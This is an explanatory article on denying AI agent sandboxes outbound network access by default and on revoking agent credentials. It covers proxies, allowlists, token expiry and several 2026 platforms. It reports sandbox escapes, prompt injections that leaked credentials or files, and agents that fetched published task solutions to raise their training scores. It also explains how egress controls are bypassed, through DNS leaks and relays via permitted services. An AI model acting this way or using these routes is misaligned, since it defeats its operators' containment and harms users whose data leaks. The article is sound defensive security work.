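# Denying outbound network access by default and revoking credentials quickly in AI agent sandboxes

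## What an agent sandbox is, and what the two controls do

An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an AI agent, and any code it runs, can read, change and reach. Two controls restrict the agent's access to outside systems. One is a network rule that blocks every outbound connection unless someone has explicitly allowed it. The other is the ability to revoke the agent's passwords, keys and tokens within a known time. Both controls are much older than AI agents, but they drew new attention after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, cites one in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

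### Agents, and why they run in a box

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program sends a language model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. A tool can be a command line, a browser or an API (an interface for calling another program). An agent with a command line can do almost anything that its user account can do.

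Ordinary software follows paths that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent generates its actions as it works, based on its goal and what it has read so far, as Anthropic explains in the deployment guide for its coding agent, Claude Code. A single task may involve installing packages, running tests and downloading files dozens of times a minute (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Sandlock*), and often no human has reviewed the code the agent runs.

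Claude Code at first relied on a person to approve each step, but this worked badly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. A sandbox replaces most of those requests with a fixed boundary, and when Anthropic added one to Claude Code, the number of requests fell by 84%. The boundary can be a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), or an operating-system feature that restricts a process. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the boundary has to sit underneath the agent because a check inside the agent's own application cannot monitor what another program does once the agent has started it.

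Designers usually assume that everything inside the sandbox boundary is hostile. *SideKernel* treats the reason an agent turns against its host as irrelevant, and Pirch and colleagues treat the model like an untrusted user in operating-system security. This is a working assumption, not a claim about how agents usually behave. It lets designers limit the harm an agent can do without having to predict why it would do it.

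### Why the sandbox has a network connection at all

The simplest sandbox has no connection to anything, which is enough for some jobs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for cloud tasks in Codex, the company's coding agent. The setup phase has network access and installs what the project needs. The agent then works offline by default. Secrets the user configured are available only during setup.

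That arrangement fails when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails because a library is out of date. The agent has to fetch a newer version, run the tests again and submit the change for review. According to *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), jobs of about this size are typical. The agent needs two outside services. One is a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, from which programmers download libraries. The other is the project's code repository, hosted in this case on GitHub.

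An agent usually also needs to reach the model itself, which tends to run on an AI company's servers, so the agent program inside the sandbox has to call the model's API at every turn of the loop. The software company Docker's "Locked Down" preset for its sandboxes blocks all outbound traffic, including traffic to model providers, and Docker's *Policies* tells users to explicitly allow whatever they need. Some jobs also involve web browsing, to read documentation or look up an error message.

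The network access and credentials an agent needs can also be used to do damage. An agent can send out private code over the same network it uses to download a library, and, as Ghosh observes, an agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere.

### Default-deny

Outbound traffic, or egress, means network connections that start inside the sandbox and go outside it. Under a default-deny rule, the network blocks every such connection unless it is on a list of exceptions, called the allowlist. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an allowlist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. A blocklist instead lists what the policy forbids. It only works against destinations that somebody already knows to be bad, and an attacker can set up a new destination in minutes.

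In most designs, an egress proxy enforces the rule. All permitted outbound traffic must pass through this server, which sits outside the sandbox and checks each request against the list.

For the agent with the failing test, the allowlist contains the package registry, GitHub and the model's API. Docker's sample list for strict control is similar, with a few package registries and github.com, but it omits the model's API, and Docker warns that this would cut the agent off from its own model. Real lists get longer. The preset for common dependencies in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 domains, including google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, which host much more than software libraries.

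A service on the allowlist may also have its own internet access and fetch or forward data on request, which gives the sandbox an indirect path to the internet. Ghosh gives the example of the server that distributes packages for the Go programming language, which fetches on its callers' behalf and could relay data from the sandbox onward.

### Credentials and revocation

Anyone can download from a public package registry, but writing to a private repository requires a credential. A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, such as a password, an API key or a token. The coding agent holds a short-lived access token, which GitHub accepts as permission to read and change this one project. There may also be a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used to get new access tokens.

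In larger organisations, an identity provider issues the tokens. This central service confirms the identities of users and agents to all the other services. It signs each token with a secret signing key that only it should have, and the other services check the signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens that look valid.

Revocation makes an issued credential stop working before it would have expired. Rotation replaces a credential or key with a new one and disables the old one. Time-to-revoke runs from the order to revoke until no system accepts the credential. The end point matters because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting a revoked token until that date, since the token itself has not changed. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) describes a stricter measure from an essay by Michał Piszczek,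 "Revocation Completion Time". That measurement ends only when someone has confirmed that the last route the policy covers no longer works, and a success message from the identity provider does not count as confirmation.

The exposure window is longer still, because it runs from the first misuse until the credential stops working. It includes the time to detect the misuse, the time to decide what to do, and the time-to-revoke. Suppose someone first misuses an agent's leaked token at noon, the team notices at two o'clock, takes ten minutes to decide to revoke it, and takes another five to do so. The exposure window is 135 minutes, and halving the time-to-revoke would shorten it by two and a half minutes.

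### Three ways things go wrong

**An outsider's text can steer the agent.** A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting instructions in a web page, a README file or a bug report, and the agent follows them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a planted command. Codex runs the command, which sends part of the project's history to a stranger's server. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all twelve of the defences they tried. McKerchar concludes that security teams should assume an injection will eventually succeed and should contain the damage from outside the model.

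**The agent pursues its task by unauthorised means.** No attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six national cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. It says that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. If that is right, better models alone will not solve this problem.

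**The operator misconfigures the sandbox.** In Codex, one setting gives commands network access and a separate one restricts that traffic to a list of allowed domains. OpenAI states that a user who turns on the first and forgets the second gets unrestricted outbound access. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar problems in two large-scale systems, both of which let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges and open outbound connections. McKerchar says most agent products ship with the sandbox switched off.

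One of Anthropic's exercises falls between prompt injection and the company's category for users who direct an agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but contained a buried instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

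### What each control does, and why neither replaces the other

Denying outbound network access by default limits what an agent can reach. If the agent or a thief has already used a credential to reach something, revoking the credential limits how long anyone can misuse it.

In the failing-test example, a comment in the bug report might tell the agent to send its GitHub token to an attacker's server. Under default-deny, the connection fails because the server is not on the list, whether or not the model follows the instruction. This is why Anthropic concluded from the emailed prompt that only limits on the environment hold in such cases. In that case, the request came from a legitimate user, so a filter looking for suspicious instructions had nothing to detect.

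Without the rule that blocks outbound connections by default, the token reaches the attacker in less than a second. The attacker then uses it from another computer, where restrictions on the sandbox have no effect, until someone revokes it or it expires.

Suppose the rule is restored, but the comment now tells the agent to delete the project's branches or copy the private code into a public project. A proxy that checks only destinations will allow both actions, because they go to GitHub, which is on the list. For this sort of reason, Wang and Zheng call allowlisting by address necessary but not sufficient. Revoking the token stops the damage here too, while the network rule does not.

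Some attacks get past both controls. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had an allowlist that included Anthropic's API, since the product cannot run without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's account. The upload used a key that the attacker had put in the file, so revoking Claude's token would not have stopped it. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

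Even very fast revocation probably wouldn't make the network rule unnecessary, because it starts only after somebody notices the misuse and can't recover data that has already left. Speed still matters, and more for agents than for people. Piszczek estimates in Lane that in the thirty seconds it might take to cut off a human user, that person manages two or three meaningful actions, while an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. To estimate the total harm, Piszczek multiplies the time to complete a revocation by the rate of accepted actions and by the average irreversible harm of each. At 100 actions a second, a token that stays valid for fifteen minutes allows 90,000 actions. That rate is more realistic for a scripted attack than for a coding agent. At thirty commands a minute, the same token allows 450, which is still enough to wreck a repository.

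Some designs use credential injection, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each approved request, so the agent never holds it and cannot leak it. But as McKerchar points out, a compromised agent can abuse a service without knowing the secret that protects it. Someone must still be able to revoke the agent's access, preferably without locking out the human whose account it is. For that reason, Cowork gives each session its own token, separate from the user's.

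### What the evidence has to settle

NVIDIA's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists outbound network control first among its mandatory measures because blocking arbitrary sites stops data theft and remote control "without additional exploits". That qualification leaves open what gets past a default-deny rule, and how often. A tight allowlist also blocks agents that need to browse or call unfamiliar services, and McKerchar considers maintaining such lists across many agents a real burden. An operator who loosens the list to get work done weakens the control.

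The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, from six agencies, recommends that credentials expire when the job is complete and that operators revoke elevated rights "immediately when finished". It doesn't define "immediately" in seconds or minutes.

There seems to be little published research testing whether network controls work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists only one paper under network egress control, and that paper tests a pair of firewalls for messages between agents against simulated attacks. Testing revocation would mean cancelling a live credential and then trying it on every service that used to accept it until all of them refuse it.

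## Design reasoning: how outbound traffic is denied by default

When the coding agent with the failing test installs a newer version of its library, it runs pip, the usual installer for Python packages, and pip has to fetch a file from the PyPI registry. The connection normally involves a name lookup, a firewall and an egress proxy. Each has access to different information about the connection, so most designs combine them.

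### From the agent's process to the registry

pip has a name, pypi.org, but computers connect to numeric IP addresses. DNS, the internet's directory of names, supplies the address. Either pip asks a DNS server itself or, if the operator has configured a proxy, pip passes the name along and the proxy does the lookup. A DNS server can refuse to look up a name, but it has no part in what happens after it answers.

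The firewall reads the address, port and protocol of each connection, but not the domain name or contents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) calls address rules insufficient because outside services, such as the registry, change their addresses. The paper's architecture runs agents on Kubernetes, a common open-source system for running containers across many machines, and relies on the networking software Cilium to turn names into address rules. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, Cilium intercepts DNS answers and generates a rule for the addresses that belong to each permitted name. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a program allowed to contact api.github.com gets a reply from it, while its request to support.github.com times out.

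The generated rule still filters by address, so it has the same limits. Large hosting networks serve many unrelated sites from one address, so a firewall that lets a program reach one of those sites also lets it reach the others.

On the big cloud platforms, a virtual machine can request information about itself from the fixed address 169.254.169.254, without a name lookup. The response can include temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. Because the request never crosses the internet, a rule that covers only internet traffic won't stop it. Blocking all outbound traffic by default will, provided the proxy won't fetch that address for the sandbox. The proxy often runs on a cloud machine too, with its own credentials, so it should check the address behind each name and refuse private and local ones, even if the name is on the allowlist.

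The egress proxy does get the hostname, because pip reaches an encrypted site by sending the proxy a request to open a tunnel to, for example, pypi.org. Pip then encrypts everything it sends through the tunnel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that the proxy cannot read or change the encrypted contents. The proxy has to rely on the hostname the program supplied, and a program can sometimes supply a permitted hostname but connect to a different site. Anthropic's own sandbox software checks only hostnames by default. For a stronger guarantee, the guide recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic.

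A decrypting proxy ends the encrypted connection itself, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. It can then check the method (GET to fetch something, POST to send something) and the path (the part of the web address after the hostname), and add a credential that the agent never holds. pip works through the proxy only if the operator has installed the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. Reflection, the company behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), installed its certificate in the operating system and again for individual programming languages. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates needed extra work, and those that accept only one particular certificate don't work with decryption at all. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can also read all the traffic it decrypts.

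If no rule permits pip's request, a firewall may silently drop it and leave pip waiting. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a proxy that instead returns an HTTP 403 error with a reason, so that tools fail at once.

### How an allowlist fails

Every list of destinations contains mistakes, but missing entries are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist. If an allowlist lacks a site the agent needs, the task fails, a developer complains and the operator adds the site. A connection to a dangerous site missing from a blocklist succeeds and probably nobody notices, so the gap can remain until someone exploits it.

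Ordinary use doesn't reveal which allowlist entries are too broad or no longer needed, and complaints only make the list longer. For example, a Cilium rule whose pattern is a single asterisk matches every name and allows traffic to every address Cilium has learned, but it wouldn't cause any of the agent's normal work to fail.

Sometimes outbound traffic is not denied by default. Cilium starts denying a container's outbound traffic only once a rule with an outbound section applies to that container. Rules usually select containers by label, so a sandbox with a misspelled label can end up with no restrictions. Podala Narasimha avoids this by starting with a rule that denies everything for the whole group of containers. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands has a similar weakness at startup. According to Anthropic, if a required component is missing, the program runs commands without the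 sandbox unless the operator has set it to exit instead.

The practical difficulty is writing the first allowlist. OpenAI warns Codex users to expect some trial and error, and offers its preset list partly for that reason. Zarov and colleagues' proxy has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would block but lets them through. An operator can use the log to see which sites real tasks contact before turning on enforcement, but the agent has open access until then.

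An allowlist can also contain deny rules, which have the same weakness as a blocklist because they only block what their author knows to list. Zarov and colleagues wanted agents to download Go packages but not the published solution to their own task. The public server for Go packages will supply any later version of the task's repository, and copies of the repository under other owners' names carry the same versions. The policy therefore denies the repository and its copies before the general rule that allows Go packages, which works only if someone knows about every copy.

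### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Agents in the Avalon-M1 sandboxes have administrator rights and can rewrite almost any file, including the system libraries and the program that carries out the platform's commands. They could also edit any firewall rules stored there, so Zarov and colleagues keep the rules outside the sandbox, in the proxy and in a Kubernetes network policy. Podala Narasimha's architecture goes further and gives the agent no network route to the server through which administrators change the cluster's settings.

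Proxy settings inside the sandbox are a weaker control if nothing else directs traffic to the proxy. Most command-line tools, including pip, read an environment variable that names the proxy, but other programs ignore it and try to connect directly. The built-in fetch function of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores it by default. Anthropic describes a container with no external network, whose only way out is a local channel to a proxy on the host. In that container, a program that ignores the proxy settings gets an error, and name lookups also fail.

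The rule also has to cover every process that acts for the agent. GitHub says the firewall for its coding agent applies only to processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, and not to setup steps or MCP servers, the helper programs that connect an agent to additional tools. Claude Code's shell sandbox also leaves a gap, because its list of permitted domains doesn't limit the built-in web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules. Anthropic recommends that operators who want one boundary around everything run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

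Two other features of that sandbox can loosen its network restrictions. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code reports the blocked host to the model, which can then request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person, a second model or nobody reviews that second attempt. Operators can disable this option. They can also turn off the sandbox's file access limits while keeping its network limits, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit Claude Code's settings file and give itself wider access on the next run. Network rules stored in a file that the agent's commands can reach therefore also depend on file permissions.

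### A policy for the failing test

Suppose a company called acme has a project called shop. The firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the egress proxy, which decrypts traffic and applies the first matching rule in the list below. The model API's address is invented.

```
1  allow  GET        pypi.org                 /simple/*
2  allow  GET        files.pythonhosted.org   /packages/*
3  allow  GET, POST  github.com               /acme/shop.git/*
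4  allow  POST       api.github.com           /repos/acme/shop/pulls
5  allow  POST       model-api.example        /v1/messages
6  deny   any        any                      any
```

PyPI needs two entries because it keeps its index on one host and the package files on another. Rule 3 covers downloading and uploading the project's code, and rule 4 lets the agent submit its change for review. Git, the version-control program, can also use the SSH protocol, which these rules can't describe. The firewall blocks SSH, so the agent has to use Git over HTTPS.

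When pip installs the pillow library, its request for `GET https://pypi.org/simple/pillow/` succeeds. pip connects to the proxy and specifies pypi.org as the destination. The proxy presents its own certificate, which pip accepts, and reads the request. The request matches rule 1, so the proxy looks up the address, confirms that it is public, makes its own connection to PyPI and returns the response. pip then downloads the package file under rule 2.

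A planted instruction in the bug report makes the agent run a command that tries to send its GitHub token in a POST request to `https://collector.example/upload`. Rules 1 to 5 don't mention this host, so rule 6 applies and the proxy returns a 403. A proxy that checked only hostnames would also refuse this request. If the command ignores the proxy settings and tries to connect directly, the firewall blocks the connection.

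**This request goes to a permitted host with the wrong path.** This time the instruction tells the agent to copy the private code into a stranger's project, with `POST https://github.com/stranger/copy.git/git-receive-pack`. An address rule or a hostname check would let the request through because the host is on the list. But the path doesn't match rule 3, so rule 6 refuses the request.

Checking paths doesn't stop every misuse of a permitted host. An instruction to delete the project's branches produces a POST to `/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack`, the same method and path as a normal upload, and only the request body differs. To stop the deletion, the operator needs a proxy that can parse Git's format, a restriction at GitHub, or a quick way to revoke the token.

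### Four designs from 2026

Podala Narasimha designed the Kubernetes architecture for agents that look after a company's servers, and treated prompt injection as a central danger. The other three designs come from companies that train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If an agent can download the published solution to a programming task, training rewards it for looking up the answer. Zarov and colleagues had removed the solution from the sandbox's copy of the repository, but in one audit they found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks had fetched the repository or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

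The Kubernetes architecture is the strictest of the four. Podala Narasimha separates the agent program from the sandbox that runs its code. The agent program may reach DNS, an internal gateway for its tools, and one model API. The sandbox usually has no outside access, and a task that needs it must go through an inspecting proxy and get a person's approval. The coding agent would have to wait for approval to download pillow, or the operator would have to install it beforehand. The work and expense of setting this up depend on the cloud provider. Amazon's standard network rules don't accept domain names, so the operator has to add Cilium or force all traffic through a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for rules based on domain names and warns of slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. Google supports at most 50 addresses for each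 domain name.

A single unit of DeepSeek's platform, DSec, serves about three million sandboxes a day. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training software specifies permissions by domain or by package mirror, and its sample session allows PyPI and denies npm. The platform enforces these permissions with small filter programs in the operating system's kernel, one set per sandbox, which check the address, port and protocol. These filters can allow or block a whole registry, but not individual packages. That matters because agents on DSec used Go package servers to get code from GitHub, and installed newer package releases to look for a finished version of what they had to write.

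Beam's operator can send requests for a registry to an internal mirror or to a selected snapshot of it. A snapshot from before the solution came out excludes the newer releases that contain it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate component for each sandbox that receives all the sandbox's packets and opens a new connection for any traffic the policy allows. Programs don't need proxy settings, and the component works the same way for containers and virtual machines. It decides what to allow based on the destination, the protocol, the preceding name lookup and, where necessary, the identity of the encrypted site. Permitted traffic then goes to a shared service that logs it under the sandbox's name and caches common downloads, which also reduces the load that large numbers of agents put on outside sites.

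Avalon-M1's proxy is the only one of the four with rules for individual paths and methods, like the policy above. For instance, machine learning tasks may download trained models from Hugging Face but not datasets. I expect the coding agent to need rules at least this specific, since only a path rule separates acme's project from a stranger's.

Podala Narasimha's evaluation consists of reasoning through hypothetical attacks, and Huang and colleagues leave the network controls out of their measurements.

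### Changing the rules during a run

A sandbox often needs more access during setup than while the agent is working. DSec and Avalon-M1 change their access policy between stages, and Codex uses the two phases already described. If the coding agent's operator knew in advance that pillow was out of date, they could install every dependency first and then remove rules 1 and 2.

When the network policy changes, a tunnel opened under the old rules may keep carrying data, because many proxies check a tunnel only when it opens. In Avalon-M1, the command that changes the policy doesn't return until the new policy is in force and every old connection has closed, including those still waiting for a reply. The agent runs its first command only after that.

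Some Avalon-M1 tasks need wider access again when the system grades the agent's work. Any background process the agent left running would then get that access too, unless the operator stops it first or grades the work in a fresh sandbox.

OpenAI gives Codex's setup scripts both full internet access and the user's secrets. Installing a package often runs code written by its publisher, so a malicious package could send out the secrets before the agent starts and any restriction applies. Limiting setup to the package registries it needs would make this harder.

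### The reach of a permitted service

An agent can reach more than its allowlist shows if a permitted service offers an indirect path. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), by the developer software company GitLab, argues that operators usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it and forget that the entry is a running service with its own flaws and network connections. GitLab wrote this after an OpenAI agent got out through a permitted package service.

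The argument is easiest to state as a graph. Each system is a node, and there is an edge from one system to another if the network rules let the first open a connection to the second. Call the sandbox *s* and the allowlist *A*, so that *A* contains every node with an edge from *s*. Let *C* be the set of services that code in the sandbox can control, in the sense of making them open connections of its choosing. Then *R*, the set of everything the sandbox can reach, is:

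```
v is in R  if there is a path  s → c1 → c2 → ... → ck → v
           in which every intermediate node c1 ... ck is in C
           (k can be 0, which gives the direct connections)
```

If *C* is empty, *R* is the same as *A*. Each service in *C* adds all its own connections to *R*, and if one of those connections leads to another service in *C*, *R* also includes that service's connections.

In a variant of the example, the coding agent gets its packages from an internal mirror, which downloads them from PyPI. The allowlist contains only the mirror, GitHub and the model's API. The mirror's own outbound traffic is unrestricted.

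| | Agent controls no service | Agent controls the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror can reach the whole internet | Mirror, GitHub, model API | Mirror, GitHub, model API, PyPI and every other public site |
| Mirror can reach only PyPI | Mirror, GitHub, model API | Mirror, GitHub, model API, PyPI |

In the top row, a flaw in one of the three services makes the sandbox's default-deny rule almost pointless. In the bottom row, the same flaw gives the agent access only to PyPI, which it was already using through the mirror. To get further, the agent would have to control PyPI itself. The mirror may also have connections to the company's internal systems, and these need to be restricted in the same way.

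The operator cannot know what is in *C*, because that depends on flaws nobody has found yet, but can list the edges and remove them. This seems to me the best reason to restrict the mirror's outbound traffic even when the mirror has no known flaw. The risk also grows with the number of permitted services that have unrestricted internet access. If there are ten, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that the agent can exploit, the chance that at least one lets the agent out is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Restricting eight of them to harmless destinations lowers it to about 2%. The 1% is invented, and real flaws may well be more common, particularly with agents that are good at finding them.

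A service can belong to *C* without having a flaw. For example, GitHub runs a project's automated tests on machines with internet access, so an agent whose token lets it change the test scripts can run code on those machines. Because GitHub is working as intended, no security update will fix this. The operator has to narrow the token's permissions or require a person's approval before the tests run.

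The egress proxy is also a node in the graph, and it has more connections than any other. An agent that took control of it could ignore the allowlist. Zarov and colleagues count their proxy among the few components they have to trust. A second firewall outside the proxy can reduce that dependence by limiting the proxy to destinations that at least one sandbox is allowed to use.

Most of GitLab's other advice is about making it less likely that an attacker takes control of the service. A sandbox that only downloads packages doesn't need the mirror's administration pages or the function that renews its access tokens, so the operator should block both. GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. An attack should be fairly easy to notice because normal traffic to a package mirror is so repetitive. Bulk uploads,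 connections that stay open and long runs of requests for packages that don't exist stand out.

### Data that leaves by permitted routes

A DNS lookup can leak data even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows, because the query, including any text in the name, eventually goes to a server that the domain's owner controls. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agents leaves this route open, since it limits connections to a handful of destinations but permits lookups of any name. Cilium can apply a separate rule to lookups. The container without a network in Anthropic's guide avoids the problem more simply, because the proxy does the lookups and can check the name first.

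Permitted sites that accept uploads are harder to deal with. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com may let data out. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict the agent to HTTP methods that normally only read, such as GET. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still send data out in its URL. The coding agent also couldn't work under this restriction, because it has to upload its change.

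The model's API may be the most awkward case because everything the agent reads goes there during normal operation. Podala Narasimha lists this among the risks that remain after all the other controls are in place. An operator can keep secrets out of the agent's context and restrict which accounts the data can go to. Google, for example, sells a control that puts a boundary around its AI services and limits where data can flow, even when a request carries valid credentials.

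## Design reasoning: how credentials are revoked and how the time is measured

The proxy rules can't prevent acme's coding agent from deleting the project's branches. If it starts doing so, acme has to cancel the credential the agent is using. How long that takes depends on how many credentials the agent has collected, who issued them and how each service checks them.

### From sign-in to expiry

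Suppose acme manages its agents through an identity provider. An administrator creates an account for the coding agent and stores a public key for it, while the agent program keeps the matching private key. At the start of a job, the program uses the private key to prove which agent it is. In the system sold by the identity provider Okta, the agent then requests an identity assertion, which is a signed statement of who is making the request, and exchanges it for an access token to the service it needs.

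acme's issue tracker and its internal package mirror both accept tokens from acme's identity provider, so the agent makes one exchange for each. GitHub issues its own tokens. The agent received a GitHub access token and a refresh token when someone at acme approved the connection, and acme's identity provider may have no record of either.

If each access token lasts an hour, the program gets another when the hour is up and the job continues. For GitHub, it does this by sending the refresh token directly to GitHub. SecureAuth, another identity company, points out that this kind of renewal never involves the customer's own identity provider. It also says that refresh tokens routinely last 90 days or longer, and that some work until somebody revokes them.

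An agent can also hand part of a job to another program, which exchanges the token it receives for a new one. Okta records the chain of exchanges inside each new token, for up to five applications. After an hour's work, one registered agent may have left tokens in a dozen places, each with its own expiry time.

### What each step of a shutdown stops

| Step | What it stops | What can keep working |
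|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's account | New sign-ins and new identity assertions | Access tokens the agent already has, and refresh tokens from services that issue their own |
| Revoke refresh tokens | Renewals | Current access tokens, until they expire |
| Revoke access tokens | Requests to services that learn of the revocation | Services that check only the signature and expiry time, and sessions already open |
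| End sessions | Requests under an earlier login | API keys and other separate credentials |
| Rotate keys | Requests and sign-ins that use the old key | Tokens that the agent obtained with the old key |

Shutting down the sandbox stops the agent, but it doesn't affect a copy of the token on somebody else's computer or another agent that got its access from this one.

acme should disable the account and revoke the refresh tokens before it revokes the GitHub access token, or do all three at once. If it revokes only the access token, the agent program will probably treat the refusal as an ordinary expiry and use its refresh token to get a new access token a second later.

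*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for revoking a token in OAuth, the set of standards that many online services use to give programs limited access. The program sends the token to a fixed address at the issuer and proves its identity, and the issuer invalidates the token. The standard requires issuers to support this for refresh tokens and recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer can revoke access tokens, then revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval. An issuer may cancel an access token and leave the refresh token working.

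A success reply from the issuer is weak evidence that a credential has stopped working. The issuer returns the same success code for an invalid token as for a live one, so an operator who pastes in the wrong string won't learn of the mistake from the reply. Lodderstedt and colleagues also accept that news of a revocation may reach some servers before others.

During an incident, the administrator often doesn't have the tokens and needs a way to revoke them through the service. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes a control from August 2026 that lets administrators revoke every credential of one type, across an organisation or, in some cases, for a single user. GitHub's earlier emergency controls applied to all of a user's credentials at once. If an agent works through a person's account with an app token, and the person uses SSH keys, acme can now cut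 off the agent while the person keeps working.

Sessions need a separate revocation step because some services check a token only at login and then rely on their own session. Revoking the token afterwards doesn't end that session.

Rotation causes the most disruption, particularly when several agents share an API key, because they all stop until each has the new one. It can also be slow. In Okta, an agent with only one public key needs a second before an administrator can deactivate the first. In an emergency, deactivating the whole agent is quicker.

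### Why tokens outlive a disabled account

A self-contained access token includes the agent's identity, its permissions, an expiry time and the identity provider's signature. When acme's issue tracker receives one, it verifies the signature with the identity provider's public key and reads the other fields. It doesn't contact the identity provider, so the check is fast and still works when the identity provider is down. The drawback is that the tracker keeps accepting the token until it expires, even if acme has disabled the agent's account. If the agent gets a one-hour token at 12:04 and acme disables the account at 12:05, the tracker accepts the token until 13:04.

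GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* documents this behavior in another product for managing agents. An administrator can suspend an agent temporarily or revoke it permanently, which the documentation calls a kill switch. In both cases, the agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire.

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the token is a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The service must check the token with the issuer on every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Token introspection is the standard way to make this check. The service sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is still active. Introspection also works for self-contained tokens.

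Asking the issuer on every request whether a token is still valid adds a delay and makes every service depend on the issuer, so services often reuse earlier answers. In *Your agent does not log in. SCIM does not know that*, a post on SecureAuth's blog, Babu warns that services may reuse an answer for tens of minutes. If acme's tracker keeps answers for 20 minutes, it can go on accepting a revoked token for up to 20 minutes.

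Alternatively, the identity provider can notify the services. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that there was no standard for such a message. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) supplied one, and the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final specification that September. Under CAEP, an identity provider sends an event to cooperating services when, for example, it revokes a session, a credential changes or a user's risk level rises. The profile covers "robotic users" as well as humans. A service that receives a revocation event can end the agent's session without waiting for the token to expire or querying the issuer on every request.

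A CAEP event can record when the revocation happened separately from when the sender created the message. A service could use these two times to measure part of the delay. They are 168 seconds apart in one of the profile's sample messages, though those numbers are only illustrative.

CAEP events only reach services that have agreed to receive them from the identity provider, and a session-revoked event has no field for a deadline. CAEP's list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and passkeys but not API keys, so the sender and receiver have to agree on their own label for those. In July, the OpenID Foundation (2026) published an interoperability profile that sets minimum requirements for senders and receivers, which should make it easier to connect products from different vendors.

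Many companies instead rely on SCIM, an older protocol for creating and removing user accounts at outside services. Babu argues that this is the wrong tool for stopping an agent, because SCIM messages are about users and not tokens. A service may respond by blocking new logins but still honour the tokens it has already issued, and an agent doesn't need to log in to renew a token. SCIM also reaches only the services a company has connected to it, and in Babu's example a company uses 150 services but has connected only its top 20. Babu gives no measurements, and SecureAuth sells an alternative. But the token problem is plausible, since SCIM leaves each service to decide what deactivating a user does to that user's tokens.

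### Okta's kill switch, June to December 2026

In June 2026, the kill switch in Okta's product for AI agents was a manual procedure with no automatic trigger. In a support article, Okta told administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server, which issues access tokens. The agent then couldn't get new tokens, but the tokens it already had remained valid until they expired or an administrator revoked them. For a near-real-time response, Okta told customers to set up monitoring alerts and write their own steps for staff to follow.

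Disabling the authorization server may also affect other agents, which gives an administrator a reason to hesitate. Since October, Okta customers have been able to put several tool servers behind one authorization server, according to Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Okta's announcements. Disabling that authorization server would presumably stop new tokens for every tool server behind it.

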